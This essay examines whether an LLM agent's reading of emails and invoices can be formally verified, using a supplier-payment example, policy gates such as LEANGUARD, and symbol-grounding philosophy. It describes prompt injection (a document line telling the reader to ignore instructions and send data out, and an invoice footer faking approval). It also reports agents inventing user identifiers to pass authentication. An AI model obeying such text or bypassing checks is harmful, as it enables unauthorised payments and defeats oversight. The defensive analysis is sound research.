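# Natural-language inputs as a perception problem for verified language-model agents

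## How text enters an agent that carries a safety proof

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts: the model, a set of tools it can call (to query a database or send a payment, for example), and an environment that the tools read from and write to. A user states a task in everyday language, and the model proposes tool calls one at a time until it judges the task complete. Businesses use such agents in customer service, software engineering and healthcare. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the effects can be irreversible, as with an unauthorised transfer or a wrong medication recommendation.

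Testing an agent shows how it behaved on the cases tried. Researchers who want more than that have begun to use formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically, to build agents whose actions come with a proof that they satisfy a safety rule. Such a proof has to be about exact objects, such as a number labelled "amount" or a true-or-false entry labelled "approved". An email from a colleague must therefore be converted into entries of that kind before a proof can cover it. A language model usually does this conversion, called the interpretation step, and researchers disagree over whether anyone can define what it means to get it right. Critics can liken it to recognising objects in camera images, a task for which nobody has managed to define correctness.

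Suppose an agent works in the accounts department of a small company, and its user writes, "Pay the supplier invoices that are due this week, but check with Dana before anything large." For each invoice, the agent keeps a record with fields for supplier, amount, currency, due date and bank account. A single formal rule forbids the agent from making any payment above 5,000 in the company's own currency without prior approval.

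### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a general definition of a guaranteed safe system. Such a system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. This certificate may be an outright proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of including too much.

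In the formal version, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set because the modeller may not know enough to commit to a single distribution. The specification assigns each pair of agent and world model a number between 0 and 1, the verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

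For the payment agent, the state consists of the open invoices, the payments made and Dana's decisions. The agent's observations include text, such as an invoice PDF or the words of Dana's reply. Taken literally, the definition requires a world model that gives the probability of each possible reply, given what Dana has decided. A modeller could avoid specifying these probabilities by allowing any reply regardless of her decision, but then the reply would carry no information about the decision, and the verifier could pass only an agent that never makes a large payment. The working systems described below instead start the proof at the record and leave the text outside it.

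This is one example of what a proof "relative to the world model" leaves open. The certificate covers whatever follows from the model, so how far it applies to real payments depends on how well the model matches them. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, an agent proved safe within the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 200 payments, this lower bound is about 82%. The proof does not supply ε, so somebody has to measure or assume it.

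Perfect knowledge of how the world changes would not be enough either. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a complete physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not imply and that people must infer from observation. The amount the company owes a supplier is also a fact of this kind, so the ledger's arithmetic can be correct even when the amount it starts from is wrong.

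They answer the general worry by arguing that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that in a world model those beliefs are at least written down where others can challenge them. They also recommend monitoring the system for signs of error while it runs, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. They allow one system to combine strict models of engineered parts with looser models of people. The payment agent would need both, since bank software is far easier to model than Dana.

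### The payment rule in formal terms

A world-model variable is a quantity in the formal model that an engineer uses to state the safety rule, such as the amount of an invoice. Its type is the set of values it can take, so the amount field accepts 4800.00 but rejects "roughly five thousand". A predicate is a statement with a blank that becomes true or false once the blank is filled. For example, "Approved(x)" is true when the approvals file has an entry for invoice record x.

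A formal specification is a rule in a language with exact meaning, so that a machine can check behaviour against it. He and colleagues write airline policies as formulas over the sequence of tool calls, for example that every cancellation must follow a check that the passenger has not yet flown. The payment rule fits the same pattern:

∀p : Payment. p.amount > 5,000 ⇒ ∃a : Approval. a ≺ p ∧ a.invoice = p.invoice

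In words, every payment p above 5,000 has an earlier approval a for the same invoice, where ≺ means "is earlier than".

A checker is sound if everything it passes satisfies the specification, so a sound checker for bank payments never passes a payment of 6,000 for an invoice with no approval on file. A sound checker may still block harmless payments.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) proved a result of this kind for a working system in *LEANGUARD*. Their software intercepts each tool call that an agent proposes and compares it with a policy written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check proofs. The theorem states that every call the software allows satisfies the policy's logical meaning. They tested it with five models on a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations in retail, airlines and telecom. The agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls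 without the software and none with it. Of the 1,702 calls that the software stopped, 338 were attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation.

Sankar and colleagues state three conditions for the theorem: the facts that reach the gate must faithfully reflect the real state of the database, every consequential call must pass through the gate, and the policy must be the right one.

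### Instructions, documents and web pages

The text that an agent reads serves different purposes. An instruction expresses what somebody wants, so it is neither true nor false, and the agent can only carry it out or fail to. A document such as an invoice contains factual claims, which can be false. A web page also contains factual claims, but nobody has vetted its author. If the payment agent looks up a supplier's new bank details online, nothing in the text itself gives it grounds to trust them.

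A passage's wording does not determine whether an agent should treat it as an instruction or as data. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise a vendor's document. One line in the document tells the reader to ignore earlier instructions and send internal data to an outside address. The line is phrased as an instruction but is part of the material to be summarised. A language model that receives its instructions and the document in one stream of text may obey it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In the accounts department, an example would be an invoice with a footer stating that Dana has already approved it.

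A gate outside the model can make the footer harmless by not counting it as evidence. Sankar and colleagues' system applies this rule to all text inside a tool's output. On a second benchmark, built to test attacks, injections hidden in material that the agent reads succeeded in 22.3% of cases without the gate and 3.8% with it. That drop overstates the method's benefit, because the agents in this experiment had no permission to change anything, and their success at legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telecom is a fairer test because legitimate tasks there seldom require a change. Success at those tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks, the more dangerous kind elsewhere in the study, fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

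### Where the proof stops

We can now go through the payment of a single invoice and mark which steps a proof can cover.

| Step | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | "Anything large" becomes "above 5,000"; "check with Dana" becomes "a prior approval" | Reading of an instruction |
| Filling the record | A model takes supplier, amount, currency, due date and bank account from a PDF | Reading of a document |
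| Selecting invoices | Software compares the due date with the first and last day of the week | Provable, given the date and a meaning for "this week" |
| Getting approval | Dana answers a message, and a model files the answer as an approval or a refusal | Reading of a reply |
| Checking the rule | The gate compares the amount with 5,000 and looks for an approval | Proved |
| Paying | The bank tool runs only if the gate allows it | Proved, if no payment can bypass the gate |

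Text therefore enters when somebody writes the rules and again whenever the agent sets a variable. Current systems take more care with the rules than with the variables. He and colleagues had a language model draft formulas from each policy document, then checked them against the policy clause by clause. The work took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. When they audited their results, they still found rules that they had encoded wrongly or left out, and corrected them. Mondl, Maisel and colleagues (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, automate more of the job. One model drafts rules in Cedar, a policy language, from the agent's prompts, tool descriptions and policy documents, and a critic reviews the drafts in a loop. A separate engine then enforces the rules without consulting the agent.

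Values get no such review, because they arrive while the agent is working. Dana's reply is the hard case, and LEANGUARD has a close parallel. When an action needs the customer's consent, the software draws up a proposal that fixes the exact action and its details. A confirmation counts only if it matches that proposal, and only once, so nobody can reuse a yes to one refund for another. The theorem establishes that such a confirmation exists and that no earlier action has used it. As Sankar and colleagues say, the proof does not cover the step that turns free conversation into a consent record. Their design calls for a trusted confirmation screen, but in the customer-service experiments a language model stood in for it. When they audited 88 conversations that a second model had flagged as breaking policy, the causes included consent records that the stand-in had generated incorrectly.

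A missing approval does little harm. Palumbo and colleagues write their policies in Datalog, a logic language in which any fact not recorded counts as false, and one of their sample rules denies a protected call that has no approval. If Dana never answers, the payment waits. Wrong entries are more dangerous. If the model reads an invoice for 480 as 4,800, the company overpays tenfold but does not break the rule, since a payment of 4,800 needs no approval. If Dana writes "fine, once they've corrected the tax" and the model records this as an approval for 20,000, the company makes a large payment that Dana had not yet agreed to, even though every line of the proof remains valid.

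### The same difficulty in camera images

Engineers of self-driving cars met this problem first. They can write an exact rule that the car must stop for pedestrians, but they cannot write a formula over pixels that is true exactly when a pedestrian is in view. *CAMUS* (2019) notes that any grid of values from 0 to 255 is technically an image, but few such grids make sense and nobody can describe which ones do. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked how to specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, answered that a formal, non-statistical specification is impossible for pedestrians. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly notes that a physicist could typically program the steering of a rocket, but not the image processing they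 use to recognise their own mother. A proof about the car can therefore show only that it stops when its recogniser reports a pedestrian, and the recogniser itself remains unproved.

Several techniques narrow the gap, but each leaves something unproved. Serrano and colleagues trained a neural network to draw a small picture of a lane marking from two numbers, the car's distance from the line and its angle to it. They could then try to prove, for whole ranges of distances and angles, that a second network's estimate of the distance stays within 0.25 metres of the truth. Any such proof covers only the pictures that the first network draws, which may not resemble a real road. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replaces the missing definition of a stop sign with another network trained to recognise stop signs. Work on perception contracts, which *Towards Unified Probabilistic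 Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) reviews, assumes a limit on the recogniser's error and uses it to prove that the rest of the system is safe.

Seshia and colleagues preferred to specify the whole car instead of the recogniser, requiring the car to keep a minimum distance from any object. Such a rule is exact, and testing against it reveals real faults. In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) searched simulated road scenes for violations of a similar rule and found that a network failed to detect traffic cones when the car behind them was orange, which led to a crash. The simulator holds the true position of every cone, but on a real road the car must rely on its sensors and recogniser.

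Dreossi and colleagues judged it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for components that perform perceptual tasks. They included "conversing in natural language" among these tasks, along with object recognition.

### Levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. Level 0 has no specification, and Level 1 relies on the intuitions of human judges. Level 2 is a natural-language specification that a black-box AI system interprets. Level 3 consists of hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express. Level 4 has logic at the top and neural components underneath, which link human concepts to physical states by training instead of definition. At Level 5, AI systems assemble the specification from parts people have audited. Level 6 consists of hand-written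 rules for comprehensive safety, and Level 7 is a complete encoding of everything humans might want.

The payment agent can fall under different levels even when its user types the same sentence. If a second language model reads that sentence before each payment and decides whether the payment complies, the agent is at Level 2, and there is no formula to prove anything about. If an engineer writes the 5,000 rule by hand and Dana approves payments by pressing a button in the accounting software, it is at Level 3. If Dana instead answers by email and a model decides whether the answer amounts to approval, the agent is closest to Level 4, because the formula is the same but the meaning of "Approved" now depends on a trained network. The fit is loose, since Level 4 concerns physical states, while an approval is a decision in somebody's mind and the email is only a report of it.

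## The argument that reading text repeats the problem of recognising objects

A critic of verified language agents can say about text what engineers say about pedestrians in camera images: nobody can write a formula over the characters of an email that is true exactly when Dana has approved a payment. The argument has five premises:

1. A safety proof concerns world-model variables, such as the amount of an invoice or the entry "approved".
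2. When an agent works from text, an interpretation step sets those variables.
3. The interpretation step is correct only if the variables match what the text means and what is the case.
4. No formal definition of that match exists apart from human judgement.
5. Text consists of discrete symbols, but this does not supply the missing definition.

The critic concludes that the guarantee for a language-model agent depends on a text-reading component that nobody has proved correct, just as the guarantee for a self-driving car depends on an unproved object recogniser.

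Premises 1 and 2 describe how engineers build these agents today, and few people would dispute them. Premise 3 sets two conditions, and a record can meet one without the other. For example, if a supplier bills the company 4,800 for goods that never arrived, a model that enters 4,800 has read the invoice correctly, but the company does not owe the money.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. The specification for a program that sorts a list is that the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order, and a machine can check this whatever the items stand for. No comparable test exists for whether an email approves a payment. The only test available is to ask a competent reader of English or, better, Dana. Premise 5 is there for people who expect text to be easier than images because it consists of letters and follows a grammar. It is the premise most open to doubt, but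 proponents' published replies concern the other steps.

A language model may read text very reliably even if no one has proved that it does. But if the argument is sound, people can only measure that reliability, so a guarantee that looks purely mathematical depends partly on empirical evidence.

### What the critics wrote

Published criticism of formal guarantees mostly concerns the physical world. None of the critics discussed here sets out all five premises for text, so the version of the argument about text extends what they wrote.

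Seshia and colleagues come closest to asserting premise 4. After discussing the module that must recognise pedestrians, they add that tasks involving communication, such as natural language processing, raise similar problems. The remark about conversation by Dreossi and colleagues suggests the same, but Seshia belonged to both teams, so the two remarks are closer to one opinion than to two independent ones. Neither team argues separately for the case of language.

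Seshia and colleagues explain why a missing definition matters to a proof. Engineers verify a large system by splitting it into components and giving each a contract, which states what the component may assume and what it must guarantee. If every component meets its contract and the contracts fit together, the whole system has the required property. Nobody can write a contract for a component they cannot specify. In the payment agent, the gate's contract assumes that the record is right, but no earlier component guarantees that.

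Machine learning uses labelled data instead, which Seshia and colleagues describe as often the only specification of correct behaviour. For the payment agent, this might be several thousand old invoices with the amounts that clerks typed in. These labels give the right answer only for those invoices, whereas a formal specification defines it for every possible input. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, illustrates the difference with a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a large table of unknown origin. He argues that 120 correct answers show only that those 120 entries are right, because no theory of the table connects them to the rest. He regards large neural networks as equally opaque.

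Testing can indicate how often a system will fail if the test cases resemble the cases to come. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a car drives a million miles safely, it probably fails less than once per million miles, as long as it stays in the same operating conditions. An accounts department cannot count on stable conditions, because fraudsters can change their invoices once they learn which ones the department catches.

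Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies of agent verification, describe this difficulty for rules rather than values. People express safety requirements in everyday language, but formal languages take expertise to use. A language model can translate from one to the other, but the meaning may change, and no system they reviewed solves this problem for open-ended tasks. If the formula is wrong, a program that checks plans can report no violation for an unsafe plan. They conclude that the quality of the specification limits how far anyone can trust the result, however powerful the verifier. Their evidence shows that present systems often lose meaning in translation, which is a weaker claim than premise 4.

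Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes a broader criticism. Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, quotes its main claims and answers them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Dickson holds that proofs apply to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, not to the world itself. He cites the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the onboard code would not make the software fail, but none that the landing would succeed or that every transistor would work. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point about any proof that an AI will behave well. People may be wrong about how the world works, and the AI may then behave differently.

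Dickson sees another major obstacle in data on initial conditions, meaning the state of everything relevant when the model's predictions begin. For a virus entering a human body, that is an enormous amount of data. The payment agent needs only a short list of open invoices, amounts, accounts and approvals, but the entries may still be wrong because they come from a model that reads PDFs and emails.

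Hatfield-Dodds (2024) maintains a widely used software-testing library and says he likes formal verification. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he locates the difficulty in the gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. He says of the design with a world model, a specification and a verifier that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody must still show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather people put that effort into asking directly what could go wrong. In the payment agent, the problem moves from everything a language model might do with a bank account to whether a five-field record is accurate. That may well be progress, because a clerk can compare a record with an invoice, but nobody can survey everything a model might do.

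Worden's account of conversation provides a reason for premise 4 that the other critics do not give. He argues that people understand each other by relying on common ground, the facts that they share and know that they share. If one person says "he will come" and another replies "we will set off then", the words alone do not determine what "he", "then" and "we" refer to. "He" means Fred if Fred is the only person in sight, "then" means the time of Fred's arrival, and "we" may or may not include Fred. Likewise, if Dana writes "fine, go ahead", the same characters can approve different invoices, depending on which message she is answering and what she and the sender both know. A formula over the characters of her email therefore cannot define approval, because approval also depends on the situation.

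Worden himself does not think such a definition is impossible. He describes a computer model of common ground, built with conventional software, and says he can prove mathematically that the speaker's and listener's versions stay synchronised. If that approach could handle ordinary business correspondence, premise 4 would describe a limit of present technology, not a permanent one. But his proof covers only his model of a conversation, so somebody would still have to show that real speakers behave as the model assumes.

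### Accuracy without exactness

Ammann's main reply on world models is that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 can still support a proof that nothing overheats. Researchers in formal methods call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that can really happen and usually for more.

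Her larger example is showing that a virus cannot infect people. She argues that it is enough to compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and find none that would let it in. This does not require predicting how often a patient will cough, which is hopeless. The test is cautious, so it would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

This reply counts against premise 3 as it stands. Suppose the company adds a rule that no payment may exceed what the invoice asks for. Instead of a single amount, the reader could return a range from l to u, and the gate could allow a payment p only if p is no larger than l. If the amount a on the invoice lies within the range, then

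p ≤ l ≤ a

and the payment obeys the rule, although the agent does not know a exactly. The variable no longer has to equal the invoice amount, since the range only has to contain it.

A wide range is easier to get right than a narrow one, but it makes the agent less useful. If the company pays the lower limit of a range of 4,700 to 4,900, it may underpay by up to 200. A lower limit of zero is always safe, but the company would then pay nothing. Seshia and colleagues describe the same problem with traffic, where a model that allows other road users to do almost anything produces so many false alarms that verification is useless in practice.

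Premise 4 also holds after the change. "The range contains the invoice amount" is still a statement about what the invoice means, which nobody has formally defined. Yes-or-no entries leave hardly any room for a margin. A reader that is uncertain about Dana's reply can return both "approved" and "refused", but the gate must then block the payment. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. That works when the proof depends little on what the person does, but the 5,000 rule depends on what Dana decided.

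### Rules that bypass the reader

Seshia and colleagues' preference for specifying the whole car is also a reply to premise 4. They propose to derive constraints on the recogniser from the minimum-distance rule, and these constraints would partially specify it. For example, the recogniser might not need to label a distant tree correctly as long as it detects everything within stopping distance. Mitra and colleagues survey techniques that aim for such system-level guarantees in machines that rely on cameras.

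Software can enforce some of the payment agent's rules without reading any text. It can cap outgoing payments at 20,000 a week, because the bank tool receives each amount as an exact number. It can also restrict payments to a list of bank accounts that an employee has entered by hand. Premise 2 is false for these rules, so the argument does not apply to them. Part of the 5,000 rule also needs no reading, since the amount it tests is the sum the agent is about to send.

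Steve Omohundro, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, defends safe DNA synthesis machines along these lines in a comment under Ammann's post. Hatfield-Dodds had objected that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that the machine would only have to check each order against a list of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board could draw up. People still have to decide what goes on the list, but they can take their time, whereas the payment agent has to interpret each email as it arrives.

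Omohundro also claims that an AI that accepts only formally stated problems could solve anything people want solved. In the accounts department, the user would fill in a form instead of typing a sentence. That would remove natural language from the instruction, but suppliers would still write their invoices however they like.

Ammann also describes a design in which the proof covers even less. An advanced controller runs the system, a cautious one stands by, and the verifier checks only that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety. She considers this easier to prove than safety in general. A company could do this by holding every payment for two days, during which a clerk can cancel it. The proof would establish that no money leaves before the two days are up. It would not depend on how well the model reads, but the clerk would have to notice any mistake the model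 made.

Other rules concern facts that reach the company only as text, such as whether Dana approved. Deriving a constraint from the rule helps a little, because the reader then has to avoid one kind of error instead of two. Under the 5,000 rule, the reader must never record an approval that Dana did not give, but missing an approval only delays a payment. However, the constraint is about Dana's decision, and nobody can restate that as a condition on the characters of her email. Cars have an advantage here because the distance to an object is a physical quantity, which engineers can measure with a laser and compare with the camera's estimate.

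### Stated assumptions and monitoring

In her remaining replies, Ammann accepts that a guarantee rests on unproved assumptions but disputes how much this matters. She argues that many people can inspect a formal specification, whereas nobody can tell exactly how a set of written principles affects the behaviour of a model trained to follow them.

The central assumption for the payment agent is that every field in the record agrees with the invoice. This is easy to understand but harder to check, because a neural network fills the fields and an auditor can only compare samples of its output with the original documents. Auditing works better for the parts of a world model that people write themselves, such as the dates that count as "this week".

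A participant in the same discussion who works on guaranteed safe AI sees a different benefit. If engineers prove that each module and each connection between modules is correct, any remaining error must be a mismatch between the world and either the model or the specification. Somebody investigating a wrong payment could then examine the reader and the rule without rechecking the gate.

Like Dalrymple and colleagues, Ammann recommends monitoring the system while it runs. She mentions a table-tennis robot whose developers trained it in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the bat's soft rubber. The imitation has no certified error bound, but a monitor could detect when real play departs from it. The ball's motion shows such a departure almost at once, whereas a misread invoice may go unnoticed until the supplier complains weeks later, and the model must then read the complaint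 too.

Seshia and colleagues propose a more systematic version, in which software works out the weakest assumptions that keep the system safe and then monitors them during operation. They report success only in very simple cases. For the payment agent, one of those assumptions would be that every recorded approval is genuine, which no sensor can observe. Hatfield-Dodds also supports monitoring, but says in his comment on the post that it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This is a reasonable complaint about the word "guaranteed", but it is unfair to a guarantee that openly depends on assumptions, since monitoring those assumptions is a sensible precaution.

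Dalrymple and colleagues give the broadest reply, that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world. They infer that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system obeys a rule, then presumably no other method can ensure it either. They also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

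The reply succeeds as a defence against rival methods, because an agent without a gate reads the same invoices with the same model and can also make payments that the rules forbid. But it gives no reason to think that anyone can prove a reading correct. The point about powerful AI has the same limit, because a model's ability to read extremely well does not prove that it has understood a particular email.

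### Whether the concession about chatbots covers agents with few actions

Ammann concedes that guaranteed safe AI does not seem a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is "such an open domain" that specifying safety formally seems intractable. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on all sorts of facts about the world. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes is harmful would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about whether someone has been harmed in borderline cases.

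Hatfield-Dodds objects in his comment that advocates set natural language aside when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but point to current and near-future AI when they argue that guarantees are important. He admits that the two arguments often come from different advocates. The objection is still reasonable, because much of current AI works through language. The payment agent is a useful test case because it reads freely written text but can take only a few actions.

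Ammann's reason concerns what it would mean for a chatbot to be safe. A chatbot's text does good or harm through the people who read it, and nobody can list in advance all the ways this could happen. The payment agent calls a bank tool with an amount and an account number, and engineers can write exact rules about those. Her concession about chatbots therefore does not cover the agent's actions. She also names supply chains among the domains that suit her approach, and paying suppliers is part of running a supply chain.

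By contrast, the agent may receive invoices from anyone, and Dana may answer in any words. Ammann also says that her approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless there are enough people for their differences to average out. A company with thousands of invoices can estimate what share of them contain mistakes, but the agent can't use that estimate to determine whether Dana's reply about one invoice was a yes.

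Dantas and colleagues report a result that shows what a small set of actions can achieve. A system called Agent-C checks each tool call while the model is still writing it, and makes the model produce a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, conformance to the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the agent's usefulness on its tasks rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. An agent can therefore comply fully with formal rules without becoming less useful, at least in closed domains.

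The other result comes from agents that carry out transactions for users. Enforcement software blocked up to 94% of their unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. One cause was that the agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. An invented identifier can have the right form, so a type check would not catch it. Dantas and colleagues caution that the finding rests on a single study and needs replication.

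A small set of actions limits the harm a misreading can do. With a weekly ceiling of 20,000 and a fixed list of accounts, the agent can at worst send 20,000 a week to the wrong suppliers on the list. The limits do not make a misreading less likely. Whether engineers can reduce that likelihood more for text than they have for images depends on premise 5.

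## Whether words are easier to tie to the world than pixels

Premise 5 of the critic's argument holds that being made of discrete symbols does not give text a definition of correct reading, although many people would expect it to help, because a computer can compare two strings exactly and a parser can split a sentence into its parts. A digital photograph is also discrete, since it is a grid of whole numbers, and that has not helped anyone define a pedestrian. Any advantage text has over images must therefore come from something else.

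A definition of correct reading would have to capture grounding, the relation that makes a symbol or variable stand for a particular thing or property in the world. The entry "invoice 17" in the payment agent's records is useful only because it stands for one specific bill. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine's symbols can be grounded at all, and some of their arguments suggest that words are less directly connected to the world than pixels are.

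### A dictionary and an octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a computer could have meaning that doesn't depend on people interpreting them. Harnad compared the machine to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. The learner can look up any word but finds only more Chinese words, which are defined the same way.

The payment agent's formal model has the same problem. "Approved(x)" points to an entry in the approvals file, the entry points to an invoice record, and the supplier's name in that record points to a row in another table. Nothing in this chain leads to Dana. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that computers also have this problem with formal representations such as first-order logic, so translating her email into logic doesn't help.

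Harnad proposed grounding the names of categories in sensory representations learned by a neural network, and building the rest of the symbol system from those names. Grounding a word such as "pallet" this way would require a camera and an object recogniser. If he is right, tying words for physical things to the world involves the same difficulties as perception.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that this only links one representation to another, without explaining what makes the sensory representation stand for pallets. The survey *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) instead traces the problem to designing a symbol system in advance and imposing it on the machine, and favours symbols that emerge as a robot interacts with its surroundings. That may suit robots, but a safety proof needs designed symbols, because an engineer has to define "approved"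 before anyone can prove anything about it.

Bender and Koller (2020) applied Harnad's worry to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to convey, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. They distinguish meaning in this sense from an expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context.

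Bender and Koller's best-known example involves two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how one speaker, B, will reply to the other, A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply convincingly with "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say such things. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected the word "sticks" with actual sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

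The prediction of failure now looks wrong, since language models often give plausible answers to questions like the catapult one, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out. They also deny that form and meaning are so cleanly separate, because people use words to describe the world and their patterns of usage carry information about it. The argument also applies only to systems trained on form alone, and developers now train models on images and on judgements of whether their answers are true as well.

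Bender and Koller's definition of understanding still holds despite these objections, and it matters more for the payment agent than the octopus example does. By that definition, reading Dana's "fine" correctly means recovering what she intended, which is not in the email. Even a reader with perfect English has to infer it or, where practical, ask her.

### Why a formal theory does not fix its own reference

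The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a more general argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Suppose that a formal theory contains every truth about some collection of things, D. An interpretation I assigns each name c a thing I(c) in D, and each predicate P the set I(P) of things it is true of. Now take any permutation π of D, which is a reshuffling that sends each thing to exactly one thing and leaves none out. Define a second interpretation J by

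J(c) = π(I(c)) and J(P) = {π(d) : d ∈ I(P)}

Because π never maps two things to the same thing, I(c) belongs to I(P) exactly when J(c) belongs to J(P). The sentence P(c) therefore has the same truth value under both interpretations. The same is true of sentences about relations between several things, and of sentences built with "not", "and", "every" and "some". The two interpretations therefore give every sentence the same truth value, although the names refer to different things.

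For example, suppose the company has two open bills for 6,000. Dana approved the one from Hartley, which is invoice 17, and refused the one from Benson. Let π swap the two bills and leave everything else unchanged. Under J, "invoice 17" stands for Benson's bill, and "Approved" stands for an odd property that Benson's bill has and Hartley's lacks. "Approved(17)" is still true, the payment rule still holds, and every line of the proof remains valid, so the proof gives no reason to prefer the interpretation the engineers intended.

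Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion about neural networks. They describe experiments in which a language model trained on text arranged colour words much as a standard colour scale arranges colours. They do not accept this as proof that the words refer to colours, because structural matches between two sets of objects are trivially easy to find.

The usual objection to Putnam is that causes fix reference. "Invoice 17" stands for Hartley's bill because the arrival of that bill led the agent to create the record. Putnam replied that this merely adds another sentence to the theory, and that a permutation can reinterpret the word "causes" as well. David Lewis and other critics answered that the causal link itself fixes the reference, whatever anybody writes about it. For engineering purposes the critics have the better case, since the bank's software sends money to a particular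 account however anyone interprets the account number. But the causal link is outside the formal theory, so a proof cannot check that "Invoice 17" refers to Hartley's bill, just as it cannot check what "pedestrian" refers to in the formal model of a car.

### Whether training can tie a model's words to things

Coelho Mollo and Millière think some language models have grounded representations. They distinguish five relations that researchers call grounding. Four of them link a word to sensory experience, other words, an understanding shared by two speakers, or a database. Only the fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation with the thing it stands for, and they argue that the other four depend on it.

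They set two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state of the system must carry information about the thing, possibly through a long causal chain, and learning or selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. The second condition explains how a representation can be wrong, because a state without that function could not fail to perform it.

A model trained on text meets the first condition through the people who wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can talk about it because others have told them about it, and a language model learns about it from people in the same way. Fine-tuning on human ratings can meet the second condition. If the raters reward true answers, training favours internal states that help the model give true answers. CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, has no apparent equivalent.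 On this theory, access to images is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, so text is at no disadvantage.

The reply has met several objections. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if, as Coelho Mollo and Millière insist, it is not evidence of understanding. A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post about their own paper complained that their standard is too low, because engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller to produce successful behaviour.

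The theory's main limitation for a verified agent is that it deliberately separates grounding from accuracy. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of a prey animal that often reacts to predators that aren't there. Its internal state still represents predators, because the function of that state is to track them. Likewise, a model might have a state that represents approval and still be wrong about whether Dana's email expresses approval.

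In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's representations may be "alien", tracking features that matter for prediction or reward without dividing up the world as people do. For example, a model might track whether a message is of the kind that usually precedes a payment. This feature would match real approval in routine correspondence but not in the unusual cases that the safety rule exists for.

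### What text offers

None of these theories gives text a clear advantage, but text has practical properties that a street scene lacks. An email reaches the agent as a string of character codes, and an auditor can later examine the same string. A photograph can also be copied exactly, but it records only what was visible from one angle, and the car has to be right about the street itself. Characters are also the units that matter to a reader. Changing a 4 to a 9 produces a different amount, whereas changing one pixel by one step makes no difference to a viewer. A scanned invoice lacks this advantage because software must first recover the characters from pixels.

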